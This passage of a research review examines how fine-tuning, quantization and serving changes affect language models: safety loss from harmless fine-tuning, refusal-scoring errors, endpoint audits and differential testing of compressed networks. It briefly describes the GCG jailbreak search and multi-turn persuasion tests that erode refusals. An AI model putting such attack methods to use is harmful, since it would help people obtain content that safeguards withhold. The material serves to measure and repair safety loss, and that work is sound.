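Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusal of harmful requests even when the training data are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and three later studies for the claim that 100 harmless examples can be enough. Filtering the training data for harmful content cannot prevent this, because the data contain none.

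Wang and colleagues followed the weights during training to see how it happens. They trained a copy of a model on harmful data and called the difference between its weights and the original's the danger direction. Moving the original's weights along this direction made its answers less safe. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and measured how far the weights moved along the danger direction:

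drift(t) = (θ_t − θ₀) · V,

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ_t for the weights after t training steps, and V for the danger direction scaled to length one.

The drift increased throughout training, while a safety score from a reward model fell from about 5 to below 1. The score was still about 4 when the drift reached 6, then fell sharply late in training, even though the drift had slowed. A longer round of fine-tuning may therefore reduce safety much more than a short round does.

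A test that uses only plain harmful requests can miss a weakness. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a medical version of Llama-2-7B-chat that refused all 100 plain harmful requests. However, GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, succeeded 31% of the time. We cannot tell how much of this weakness came from the medical training without the original model's rate under the same attack.

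Chhabra and colleagues reduced the rate to 4% without any training. They took the direction linked to refusal in the original model's activations and changed the medical model's weights to strengthen the part of a layer's output along that direction. Using the medical model's own refusal direction instead reduced the rate only to 25%. However, the success rate of one other attack rose from 1.4% to 2.8% after the repair.

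### Three small models in medicine, law and finance

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) adapted TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to healthcare, law and finance. It trained each model for each domain on either ordinary or deliberately misleading data, using four training strategies and three random seeds per combination, for a total of 216 runs.

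Two tests were unrelated to the new domains. The first, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often answer falsely, and the version used here measures how much probability a model assigns to the true answers. The second used 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of 24 refusal phrases.

The table gives results for ordinary data and plain LoRA training, averaged over the three runs. TinyLlama is missing because the original model already complied with all 200 requests.

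| Model and domain | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, adapted | Compliance, original | Compliance, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 53.1% | 46.2% | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, law | 53.1% | 52.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 53.1% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 43.4% | 40.8% | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, law | 43.4% | 45.6% | 8.5% | 10.2% |
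| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 43.4% | 45.6% | 8.5% | 11.2% |

Truthfulness changed in both directions. Gemma lost 5.6 to 6.9 points in healthcare and finance, while Llama gained about 2 points in law and finance. Compliance increased in all six rows, and in 11 of 12 when the rows with misleading training data are included. The mean increase across the 12 was 3.3 points. Misleading data had no consistent effect on either measure.

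Most of the increases in compliance are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 4.3 points, and Paramkusham reports no significance tests. The clearest increase is Gemma's rise of 10.3 points in healthcare.

On average, none of the three strategies meant to preserve safety reduced compliance in Gemma and Llama. Safety replay, which mixes the domain data with conversations from a safety dataset, raised compliance by a further 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma in healthcare. Compliance also depended heavily on the random seed. It was 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% in three otherwise identical runs of Gemma on finance data.

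The likely cause is the safety data, which consisted of the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations released by Anthropic. Most of these replies are helpful answers, not refusals. An adapter trained on such replies alone raised Gemma's compliance from 1.5% to 24.5%. In law and finance, the replay runs also used over four times as much domain data as the plain runs. That difference cannot explain the largest rise, which was in healthcare, where both used the same 9,502 domain examples.

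Another strategy, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two replies. It had almost no effect because the models learned almost nothing from it. The loss stayed near 0.693 (ln 2), the value for a model that favours neither reply.

The last strategy merged the domain adapter with a safety adapter, and its result depended on a detail of the arithmetic. The intended sum is B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂, where B₁A₁ is the domain adapter and B₂A₂ the safety adapter. An earlier implementation added the tables before multiplying them:

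(B₁ + ½B₂)(A₁ + ½A₂) = B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ½(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

This halves the intended share of the safety adapter and adds two unwanted products. The earlier version, which also left out some of the safety adapter's layers, raised compliance in Gemma and Llama by 9.1 points over plain adaptation. The correct sum raised it by 1.3 points but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 3.8 points.

### A false collapse caused by apostrophes

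Because of a scoring error, the first version of Paramkusham's paper wrongly reported a dramatic loss of safety after legal training. Llama 3.2 1B appeared to comply with 70% of the harmful requests, up from 13% before the training.

The scoring script searched the first 600 characters of each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", typed with a straight apostrophe. The models often wrote the same words with a curly apostrophe, which a computer stores as a different character. The script found no match and counted these refusals as compliance. Paramkusham had saved the replies, so the correction only required converting the curly apostrophes to straight ones and counting again:

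| Llama 3.2 1B | Compliance, first count | Compliance, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| After legal training, run 1 | 84.0% | 10.5% |
| After legal training, run 2 | 49.0% | 12.0% |
| After legal training, run 3 | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| After legal training, average | 70.2% | 10.2% |

The real increase was 1.7 points, not 57.2. Using the same script before and after training did not cancel the error, because the script missed refusals in 4.5% of the original model's replies but in 60% of the adapted model's. Legal training had evidently changed how the model typed or worded its refusals much more than how often it refused. All three runs had the same fault, so repeating the experiment did not help. Reading a small sample of the replies would have exposed the fault.

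The error was even larger for the safety adapter on its own. The first count gave compliance of 98.5% for Llama and 99.5% for Gemma, while the corrected count gave 10.5% and 24.5%. The revised paper of September 2026 still contains an old conclusion, after the new one, that repeats the false finding of a collapse.

The corrected figures are still imperfect because off-topic replies count as compliance and refusals in unusual words can go unrecognised.

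### Medical models and their general counterparts

Medical language models are often fine-tuned versions of public general-purpose models, so researchers can compare the two. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them using conversations in Japanese that lead a model step by step towards a breach of medical ethics. The test set has 2,345 three-turn conversations, which draw on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two language models scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 10 (safe).

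Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety, while II-Medical-8B, a medical model fine-tuned from it, scored 4.50. Of the two models with 32 billion weights, the general one scored 6.40 and the medical one 4.85. These results show that medical training can be accompanied by a loss of safety, but both pairs come from the same two model families, so they don't show how common this is. Across all 22 models in the study, the median score fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 5.5 for the third, so a test with single questions would have made most of them look safe.

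Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested how stable a model's medical judgement is. In one set of 40 cases, the model first read a consistent description, then one in which the patient's account contradicted the findings, for example when a patient denied alcohol use despite clear laboratory evidence of it. Shen and colleagues counted how many initially correct judgements became wrong. These changes occur within one model between two descriptions of a case, unlike flips, which occur between an original model and its modified copy.

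| Model | Correct, consistent version | Of these, wrong after the contradiction | Correct, contradictory version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 of 40 | 9 (27.3%) | 26 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B after medical training | 28 of 40 | 14 (50.0%) | 20 of 40 |

The medical model's scores on clean cases gave some warning, although the paper concludes that they gave none. They fell from 33 to 28 in this set, and from 38 to 34 in another set of 40 on judging which complaint is most urgent. In total, the medical model got five fewer cases right in the consistent version and six fewer in the contradictory one, so most of the loss was visible without the stress test. The difference between 9 of 33 and 14 of 28 could also be due to chance.

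The largest comparison found no general effect of domain adaptation. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) gave language models that controlled a simulated hospital robot 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. A language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

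The medical model had fewer violations than its general counterpart in seven of 14 pairs. The average violation rate was 3.4 points lower in the medical models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

However, individual families moved in opposite directions. The UltraMedical models committed fewer violations than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models committed more. The MedGemma model with 4 billion weights did worse than its counterpart, and the one with 27 billion did better. The significance test checks only for an average shift across the 14 pairs, so these gains and losses can cancel out, as opposite flips do in an accuracy score. A hospital that adopts one of these models therefore needs the result for that specific model.

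### Why the effects differ in sign

The training data determine the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. As with pruning, a small change d in the weights changes the loss on some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, by about g·d, where g is the gradient of that loss. Fine-tuning computes d only to reduce the loss on the new examples, so g·d can be negative, which improves the behaviour, or positive, which worsens it.

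Wang and colleagues score each training example by how far one training step on it would move the weights along the danger direction, compared with a safety direction obtained by training a copy of the model to prefer safe answers. Two datasets on the same subject can thus have opposite effects. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training on clinical questions and answers rewards a model for following instructions, which may make it less likely to refuse requests. They take UltraMedical as evidence that medical training need not have this effect.

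The effect of adaptation also depends on how the model behaved beforehand. Paramkusham's adapter trained only on HH-RLHF replies made Gemma more compliant but lowered TinyLlama's compliance from 100% to 88%. TinyLlama had refused nothing before training, so it could not become more compliant, while Gemma had almost no room to improve. This dependence on the starting point may partly explain why some medical models improved in the robot test. Every Llama model there, general or medical, violated the principles in more than 60% of cases, so the general ones had plenty of room to improve.

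Finally, the tests measure different things. Legal training made Llama 3.2 1B score better on TruthfulQA and slightly worse on harmful requests. Neither result predicts how the model would respond to three turns of persuasion or to an instruction to ignore an alarm.

### Adaptation followed by quantization

Developers often adapt a model and also quantize it. To find out whether the two effects add up, a study needs four versions of one model: the original, an adapted one, a quantized one, and one that is both. If s is the score on some test, the interaction is

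s(both) − s(adapted) − s(quantized) + s(original).

The interaction between adaptation and quantization is zero if their effects add. For example, if the refusal rate is 98% in the original network, 94% after adaptation alone and 96% after quantization alone, additive effects would give 92% after both.

None of the adaptation studies above tested all four versions. Paramkusham trained the adapters on models stored in 4 bits but ran the tests in 16 bits. The results therefore don't cover using the adapters with a model kept in 4 bits.

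The stress test by Shen and colleagues included a medical model with 8 billion weights and a 4-bit model, but the 4-bit model was a version of Qwen3-32B without medical training. According to the paper, quantization caused a 73% loss in the 4-bit model's ability to extract information. However, the paper calculated this loss relative to Qwen3-Max, a different model, so the figure does not isolate the effect of quantization. Q-realign, described earlier, quantizes fine-tuned models, but it adjusts the rounding to repair them. These studies therefore do not show whether the effects of ordinary adaptation and ordinary quantization are additive.

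The margin model gives a reason to expect that the effects of adaptation and quantization often will not add up. Suppose every refusal has a margin of 1.0 in the original model and quantization adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2.3% of the refusals flip. If adaptation first halves the margins to 0.5, it changes no refusals by itself, but the same quantization then flips about 16%. Adding the separate effects would predict 2.3%, so tests of the adapted model at full precision and of the quantized original would both miss most of the loss.

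If a developer merges a small adapter into the weights before rounding them, rounding may also undo part of the adaptation, as it can undo unlearning. This could restore refusals that the adaptation had weakened, or remove the skill the adaptation was meant to add.

Measuring the interaction takes more test items than measuring either effect alone, because it combines the errors of four scores. If each version gets a different set of 200 requests and refusal rates are near 90%, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about 8 percentage points. Giving all four versions the same requests usually reduces this margin, but an interaction of 2 or 3 points would still be hard to detect with 200 requests.

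## Observations of models in service

In the experiments so far, researchers altered a network themselves, so they knew what had changed. People who use a language model over the internet send requests to an endpoint, an address at which a company runs the model, and usually see only the answers. The company may have quantized the weights, changed the settings or replaced the model. An outside observer can often show that an endpoint differs from the original model but rarely tell which change caused the difference.

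### Comparing endpoints with the published weights

When a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model as a reference and compare it with an endpoint that is supposed to serve it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test for this comparison. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the reference and the endpoint, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Comparing single answers would not work, because a model that picks tokens at random rarely writes the same text twice.

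The test counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character. Let A be the average share of matching positions between two reference answers, B the share between two endpoint answers, and C the share between one of each. The test statistic is

A + B − 2C.

If all three shares are 20%, the statistic is zero. If C is 15%, it is 0.10. To see whether chance could explain this value, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint" many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

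In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies, which served four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints did:

| Company | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---:|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 of 4 each |
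| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

An endpoint that passes the test may still run a modified copy. Together disclosed that it used quantization, yet the test flagged none of its endpoints. (The paper states that Liang is a co-founder of Together and that the company did not see the results before publication.) In trials with known changes, such as 4-bit storage, the test had a median detection rate of 77% with ten answers per prompt. It was less sensitive when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it had to in the audit.

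A failed test does not identify the cause. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But the Perplexity version's answers to a prompt were unusually alike, which could come from a setting that makes the choice of tokens less random. A large distance also does not always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

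### Prompts that look like changed weights

Many companies add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added three different system prompts to five small models without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases. For three of the five models, a system prompt of one blank space was enough to cause this error.

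Wang and colleagues compared the number of input tokens reported by 75 endpoints with the number they expected. In 44% of cases, the endpoint departed from the model's official chat template, the format that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A different template can change the model's output, so an audit may flag some endpoints that run exactly the published weights.

As an alternative, Wang and colleagues compare which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as one of three calendar programs. This test raised only one false alarm in the 15 cases. It reported a difference in two of nine commercial endpoints, while the older test reported a difference in eight of them. Nobody outside the companies knows what those endpoints ran, so the results do not show which test was right. The main experiments did not include quantized copies, so the tool test may overlook quantization.

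Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) could narrow down the cause a little further in *DiFR*. They asked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B for answers with the randomness turned off, then ran the same text through the published weights. Wherever the provider's token was not the one the published weights scored highest, they measured the gap between the two scores. They did the same with their own 8-bit and 4-bit copies to learn what gaps quantization produces.

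In November 2025, Groq's endpoint was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's was close to the 8-bit copy, as the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

For this model, Groq and DeepInfra ranked in the opposite order from 2024, when Gao and colleagues flagged Groq's endpoint but not DeepInfra's. The tests differ, so the companies may not have changed anything, but a single audit is a poor guide to how an endpoint will compare with others a year later.

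### Replaced models

A company can also serve a different model under the advertised name. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies models by comparing their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" with those of 94 known models. In October 2026, he tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to competing providers. The answers from 92 endpoints best matched the advertised model.

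One of the four exceptions was almost certainly a different model from the one advertised. Two of three replies from an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave the model's name as Gemma 4. The endpoint also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, the same as Gemma 4 endpoints, while other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it served Meta's official 8-bit release, but did not explain the token counts. Another exception looked like the advertised model, Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the other two.

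Smaller differences were much more common. When Parikh compared each endpoint with others that offered the same model, 22 of the 96 stood out, including the four exceptions. One source of difference was the reasoning setting. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. This comparison cannot reveal a change that all providers share, as it would be if they all stored a model in 8 bits.

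Replacement appears to be more common among unofficial resellers of closed models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints at three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in accuracy is not enough to determine which model was running. They do not extend their figures to the 14 other resellers they identified.

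### Changes over time

An endpoint can change the day after an audit. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that most audits cost too much to repeat regularly, so model updates go largely unmonitored. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a cheap monitoring method. It looks for prompts where the top candidates for the first word are so nearly tied that the model gives more than one of them even at the lowest randomness setting. As the margin model predicts, a very small change in the weights is enough to break such a tie.

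Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Two other changes may have been similar replacements.

Eight in 53 may not reflect how often endpoints change in general, because the researchers selected mainly cheap endpoints and could monitor only those where they found near-ties. The method can also detect a single step of fine-tuning in many models, so some of the changes it reports may be too small for any user to notice.

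The clearest explanation for a change reported in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) was a switch of hardware supplier, not compression. The monitoring system flagged the change in December 2025 in Kimi K2, an open-weight model served by the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched suppliers after a machine failed.

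### Vendor checks for Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, the company that developed Kimi K2, tests other companies' versions against its own service. It also competes with these companies for customers. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and examines the tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software. It uses two measures:

- Trigger similarity compares when the two versions call a tool. If both do so on a requests, only the vendor's on b and only Moonshot's on c, it is 2a/(2a + b + c).
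- Schema accuracy is the share of the vendor's tool calls that have the required format.

These are some of the results of 15 November 2025 for the version of Kimi K2 called 0905:

| Service or software | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | at least 80% | 73.1% |
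| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Moonshot compared several runs of its own service to see how much they differed by chance. The average similarity was only 84%, so Moonshot accepts any similarity above 80%. By that standard, Groq and Nebius differed from Moonshot's service by more than chance.

DeepInfra did well on both measures, although in the same month Leshin and colleagues found that its answers for this model changed at almost every check. Evidently, an endpoint's answers can change while a particular skill stays intact.

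The low schema accuracies probably result more from software than from weights. SGLang and vLLM, which are programs for running models rather than vendors, had scores close to Together's. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account on the vLLM project's site, traces the problem step by step. In the first test, vLLM produced only 218 valid tool calls, when about 1,200 should have been possible.

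The software left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, inserted stray text where an earlier message was empty, and discarded tool calls whose identifiers deviated slightly from the expected format. After corrections to the chat template, which did not change the weights, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents these by restricting the tokens the model can choose.

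Incorrect decoding settings were another common cause. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for a later model, K2 Thinking, to these settings. Moonshot's newer set of checks includes a mathematics test with long answers, because short tests can miss damage from quantization.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Even a company that controls both the model and the servers can take weeks to notice a change. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some answers from its Claude models had become worse in August and early September. Three software faults caused the decline, not deliberate compression, and Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

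The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to that model at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The third fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computes next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but on one type of chip the software ran some steps in 32 bits. Different steps could therefore give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes left the most probable token out of the choice.

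Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. Both round to 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one step sets a cut-off at the 32-bit value of 0.4012 and another compares the 16-bit values with it, even the most likely token falls below the cut-off.

Anthropic's engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch in precision and took the workaround out. Removing the workaround exposed a second bug, which caused the August fault. This bug was in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one and moved more steps to 32-bit precision.

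Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and partly because the scores were noisy. The first fault is hard to detect from an average score. If 0.8% of the requests in a test of 1,000 items fail, accuracy falls by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points at an accuracy of 75%. With the third fault, the same prompt could also work once and fail the next time.

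Complaints from users prompted the investigation, but privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic later developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### The same network at another hospital

A network can also do worse in use when its inputs change, even if its weights and software stay the same. In 2018, for example, Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals than on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data.

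One network learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 82% of the time on X-rays from Indiana University.

Zech and colleagues had access to the networks and the images, so they could look for a cause, which auditors of endpoints usually cannot do. They found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images than in those from the National Institutes of Health, so recognising the source helped a network score well on the combined data from those two sources, but it did not help on the images from Indiana.

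## Tests that compare a modified network with its original

A developer who has pruned, quantized or adapted a network still has the original, so they don't have to guess what changed, as an outside auditor of an endpoint does. They can run both versions on the same inputs, either to search for inputs on which the versions disagree or to measure how often and in which direction they disagree on a fixed test set.

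### Differential testing

Differential testing means running two versions of a system on the same inputs and looking for outputs that differ. William McKeeman proposed it in 1998 as a way to find bugs in ordinary software. For example, if two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug.

Comparing the two networks requires no correct labels, because the original's output serves as the reference. If the networks give an image different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so the developer can use any number of unlabelled images, or make new ones. But the comparison can't reveal errors that both networks share, and some of the differences it finds are cases where the modified network corrects an error in the original.

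Domain adaptation is meant to change how a network behaves on the target domain, so comparing the adapted network with its original is useful mainly for behaviour that should stay the same, such as answers on the source domain or refusals of harmful requests.

A test of a language model should run both versions on the same text, as in Felicio's measurements, because one changed token can alter everything that follows. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B quantized to 5.7 bits per weight, when given the original's replies, would have produced a different next token at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%). *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) uses differential testing to look for disagreements that affect safety between copies of one model running at different numerical precisions.

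### How DFLARE finds a flip

A standard test set may contain very few images that a network and its modified version label differently. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2023), Tian, Zhang and colleagues examined a ResNet-20 network that scored 91.20% on CIFAR-10 both before and after 8-bit quantization. The two versions disagreed on only 62 of the 10,000 test images. Their tool, DFLARE, creates new images on which the two versions disagree. It uses only the probabilities that each version assigns to the labels, because phone software often provides nothing else.

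DFLARE starts from a seed, an image that both versions label alike, and then repeats four steps:

1. Apply one mutation to the best image so far. There are six mutations: one changes random pixels, two add noise and three blur the image.
2. Run both versions on the result. If their labels differ, stop and return the image.
3. If the labels agree, score the image, and keep it as the new best image if it scores at least as high as the old one.
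4. Choose the next mutation, favouring those that have raised the score most often. Give up after 180 seconds.

The score is

H = 1000 × |p − q| + N,

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to their top label. N is 1 if this pair of outputs is unlike any seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. If the original is 97% sure of its answer and the copy 91%, the first term is 60, so N matters only when two images have almost the same first term.

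N is still important. When Tian and colleagues left it out, the average success rate fell from 100% to 83%, and the search needed about 55 times as many queries on average. (A query runs one image through both versions.) The success rate fell most on handwritten digits, probably because both versions are almost certain about most digits, so |p − q| hardly changes and can't guide the search.

The choice of mutation matters much less. DFLARE ranks the six mutations by how often each has raised the score, then proposes one at random. It always accepts a mutation ranked above the last one used, and accepts one ranked k places below it with probability (5/6)^k. Choosing mutations purely at random took only 5% more queries.

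Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of networks, each consisting of an original and a copy compressed by pruning, quantization or distillation. They used 500 seed images per pair. From every seed, DFLARE produced an input that the two networks classified differently, taking 0.52 seconds and 25 queries on average. It also worked on two speech recognition models after the team replaced the image mutations with changes in speed, pitch, timing and volume. In one recording, the original model transcribed a word as "assumed" and the quantized copy transcribed it as "summed".

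The number of queries might show which copy is closest to its original, which a success rate of 100% for every pair can't do. Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of a VGG-16 network, each with a different layer pruned. The copies' accuracies were all between 86.24% and 86.37%, but flips were much harder to find when the pruned layer was one of the last. In a separate test, the search needed fewer queries when more weights had been altered. The team didn't check whether copies that need more queries also have fewer flips on real images.

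### DiffChaser, CompD and DiffGAN

DiffChaser, an older tool, keeps a pool of mutated images, combines them in pairs and runs many of them through both versions in each round. Its score measures how close one of the versions is to a tie, not how far the two versions differ. Tian and colleagues gave both tools the same mutations and the same time limit:

| Network and compression | Success, DiffChaser | Queries, DiffChaser | Success, DFLARE | Queries, DFLARE |
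|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LeNet-4, pruned (digits) | 99.4% | 6,173 | 100% | 18 |
| ResNet-20, quantized (CIFAR-10) | 74.1% | 1,511 | 100% | 10 |
| ResNet-50, quantized (ImageNet) | 21.1% | 1,702 | 100% | 19 |
| ResNeXt-101, quantized (ImageNet) | 12.0% | 2,030 | 100% | 34 |

CompD, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, uses the networks' gradients. It computes how to change each pixel to make the original more confident in its label and the copy less confident in that label, then changes the image accordingly in up to ten small steps. Integer weights have no gradient, so for quantized networks CompD generates the images using a floating-point simulation of the copy, then tests them on the quantized copy itself.

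CompD used 5,000 seeds to make 50,000 images for each modified network. Depending on the network, between 554 and 2,751 of these images changed the label the modified network gave but not the label the original gave. A ResNet18 with 75% of its weights pruned had 1,959 such images, although its accuracy was 95.80% both before and after pruning.

DFLARE and CompD alter existing images. DiffGAN, by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), makes new ones with a generator, a network trained to turn a list of 100 numbers into a realistic image. DiffGAN searches by changing and combining these lists. It favours images on which the two networks' outputs are far apart, with a bonus if their labels differ, and images unlike those it has already found.

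In the same running time, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, a tool that mutates existing images. But all eight pairs in this test were separately trained networks, which usually disagree more often than a network and its 8-bit copy, so the result may not hold for compressed copies. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left DFLARE out of the main comparison because it stops at the first disagreement for each seed and because repeated runs from the same seed gave nearly identical images.

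### Whether the found inputs are realistic

A search can show that some input causes a flip, but not how often users will send one. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, DFLARE found a flip near every seed, while only 0.62% of the ordinary test images caused one.

Tian and colleagues argue that their inputs are realistic because cameras produce noise and blur, and random pixel changes imitate dirt on a lens. They did not test this on real photographs. CompD's images look almost the same as the seed images, but no camera would produce pixel changes calculated to make two particular networks give different outputs.

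Aghababaeyan and colleagues had three people judge whether samples of the images still showed a recognisable digit or object. Depending on the pair of networks, 71–91% of DiffGAN's images passed, compared with 58–82% of DRfuzz's. A recognisable image can still be very unlike the images a network receives in use.

Tests on naturally or artificially shifted data give better estimates of how often predictions flip. In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues quantized eight networks with Google's and Apple's tools for phones. Shifted data produced more flips than the ordinary test set in 82% of their comparisons. For one 8-bit digit classifier, adding fog to the images raised flips from 14 to 542 out of 10,000.

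### Repairing what a search finds

Tian and colleagues also used the images they found to repair the copies. They trained a small extra network to predict the original's label from the copy's output probabilities, and tested it on equal numbers of flips and ordinary images. In the best case, a pruned LeNet-4, it reduced disagreements by 48.48%. On average, it corrected 32.73% of the flips but created a new disagreement on 4.17% of the ordinary images, a net reduction of 28.56%.

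Ordinary images far outnumber flips in real use, so the repair can create more flips than it corrects. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, it corrected 15.04% of the flips and broke 0.52% of the ordinary images. At the same rates, it would correct about 9 of the 62 flips in the standard test set and create about 52 new ones. DFLARE still found a flip from every seed in the six repaired copies that the team searched again, but it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries.

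Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the copy on the images they had found, using the original's answers as labels. This reduced the flips among the 1,959 images to 617 in the pruned ResNet18. On images kept out of the fine-tuning, flips fell from 991 to 477. Accuracy hardly changed. However, a new search of the repaired copies did not find clearly fewer flips than before.

Hu and colleagues tried a third approach, retraining the original on inputs that had flipped and then quantizing it again. For a ResNet50 that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, 445 of the 469 old flips disappeared, but 438 new ones appeared. The total fell in seven of the eight networks, in one case from 540 to 401, so their conclusion that retraining fails to reduce it is slightly too strong. But they apparently counted flips on the same images they had added to the training data, which should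 make retraining look better than it is.

In the margin model, flips return because retraining changes the scores of all inputs. It widens the margins of the inputs it uses, but leaves some others with top scores so close that the next rounding can reverse their order. Images found by search are therefore more useful for learning which kinds of input are likely to flip than for repairing the copy.

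### Statistics for a fixed test set

Suppose compression changes b = 60 answers on a 1,000-item test set from right to wrong and c = 40 from wrong to right. The flip rate is 10%, and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Items that did not flip drop out. If the copy is neither better nor worse overall, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the exact formula:

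P = min{1, 2 × Pr[Binom(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]}.

In the example, P is 0.057, twice the probability of getting 40 or fewer heads in 100 tosses. The shift is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level.

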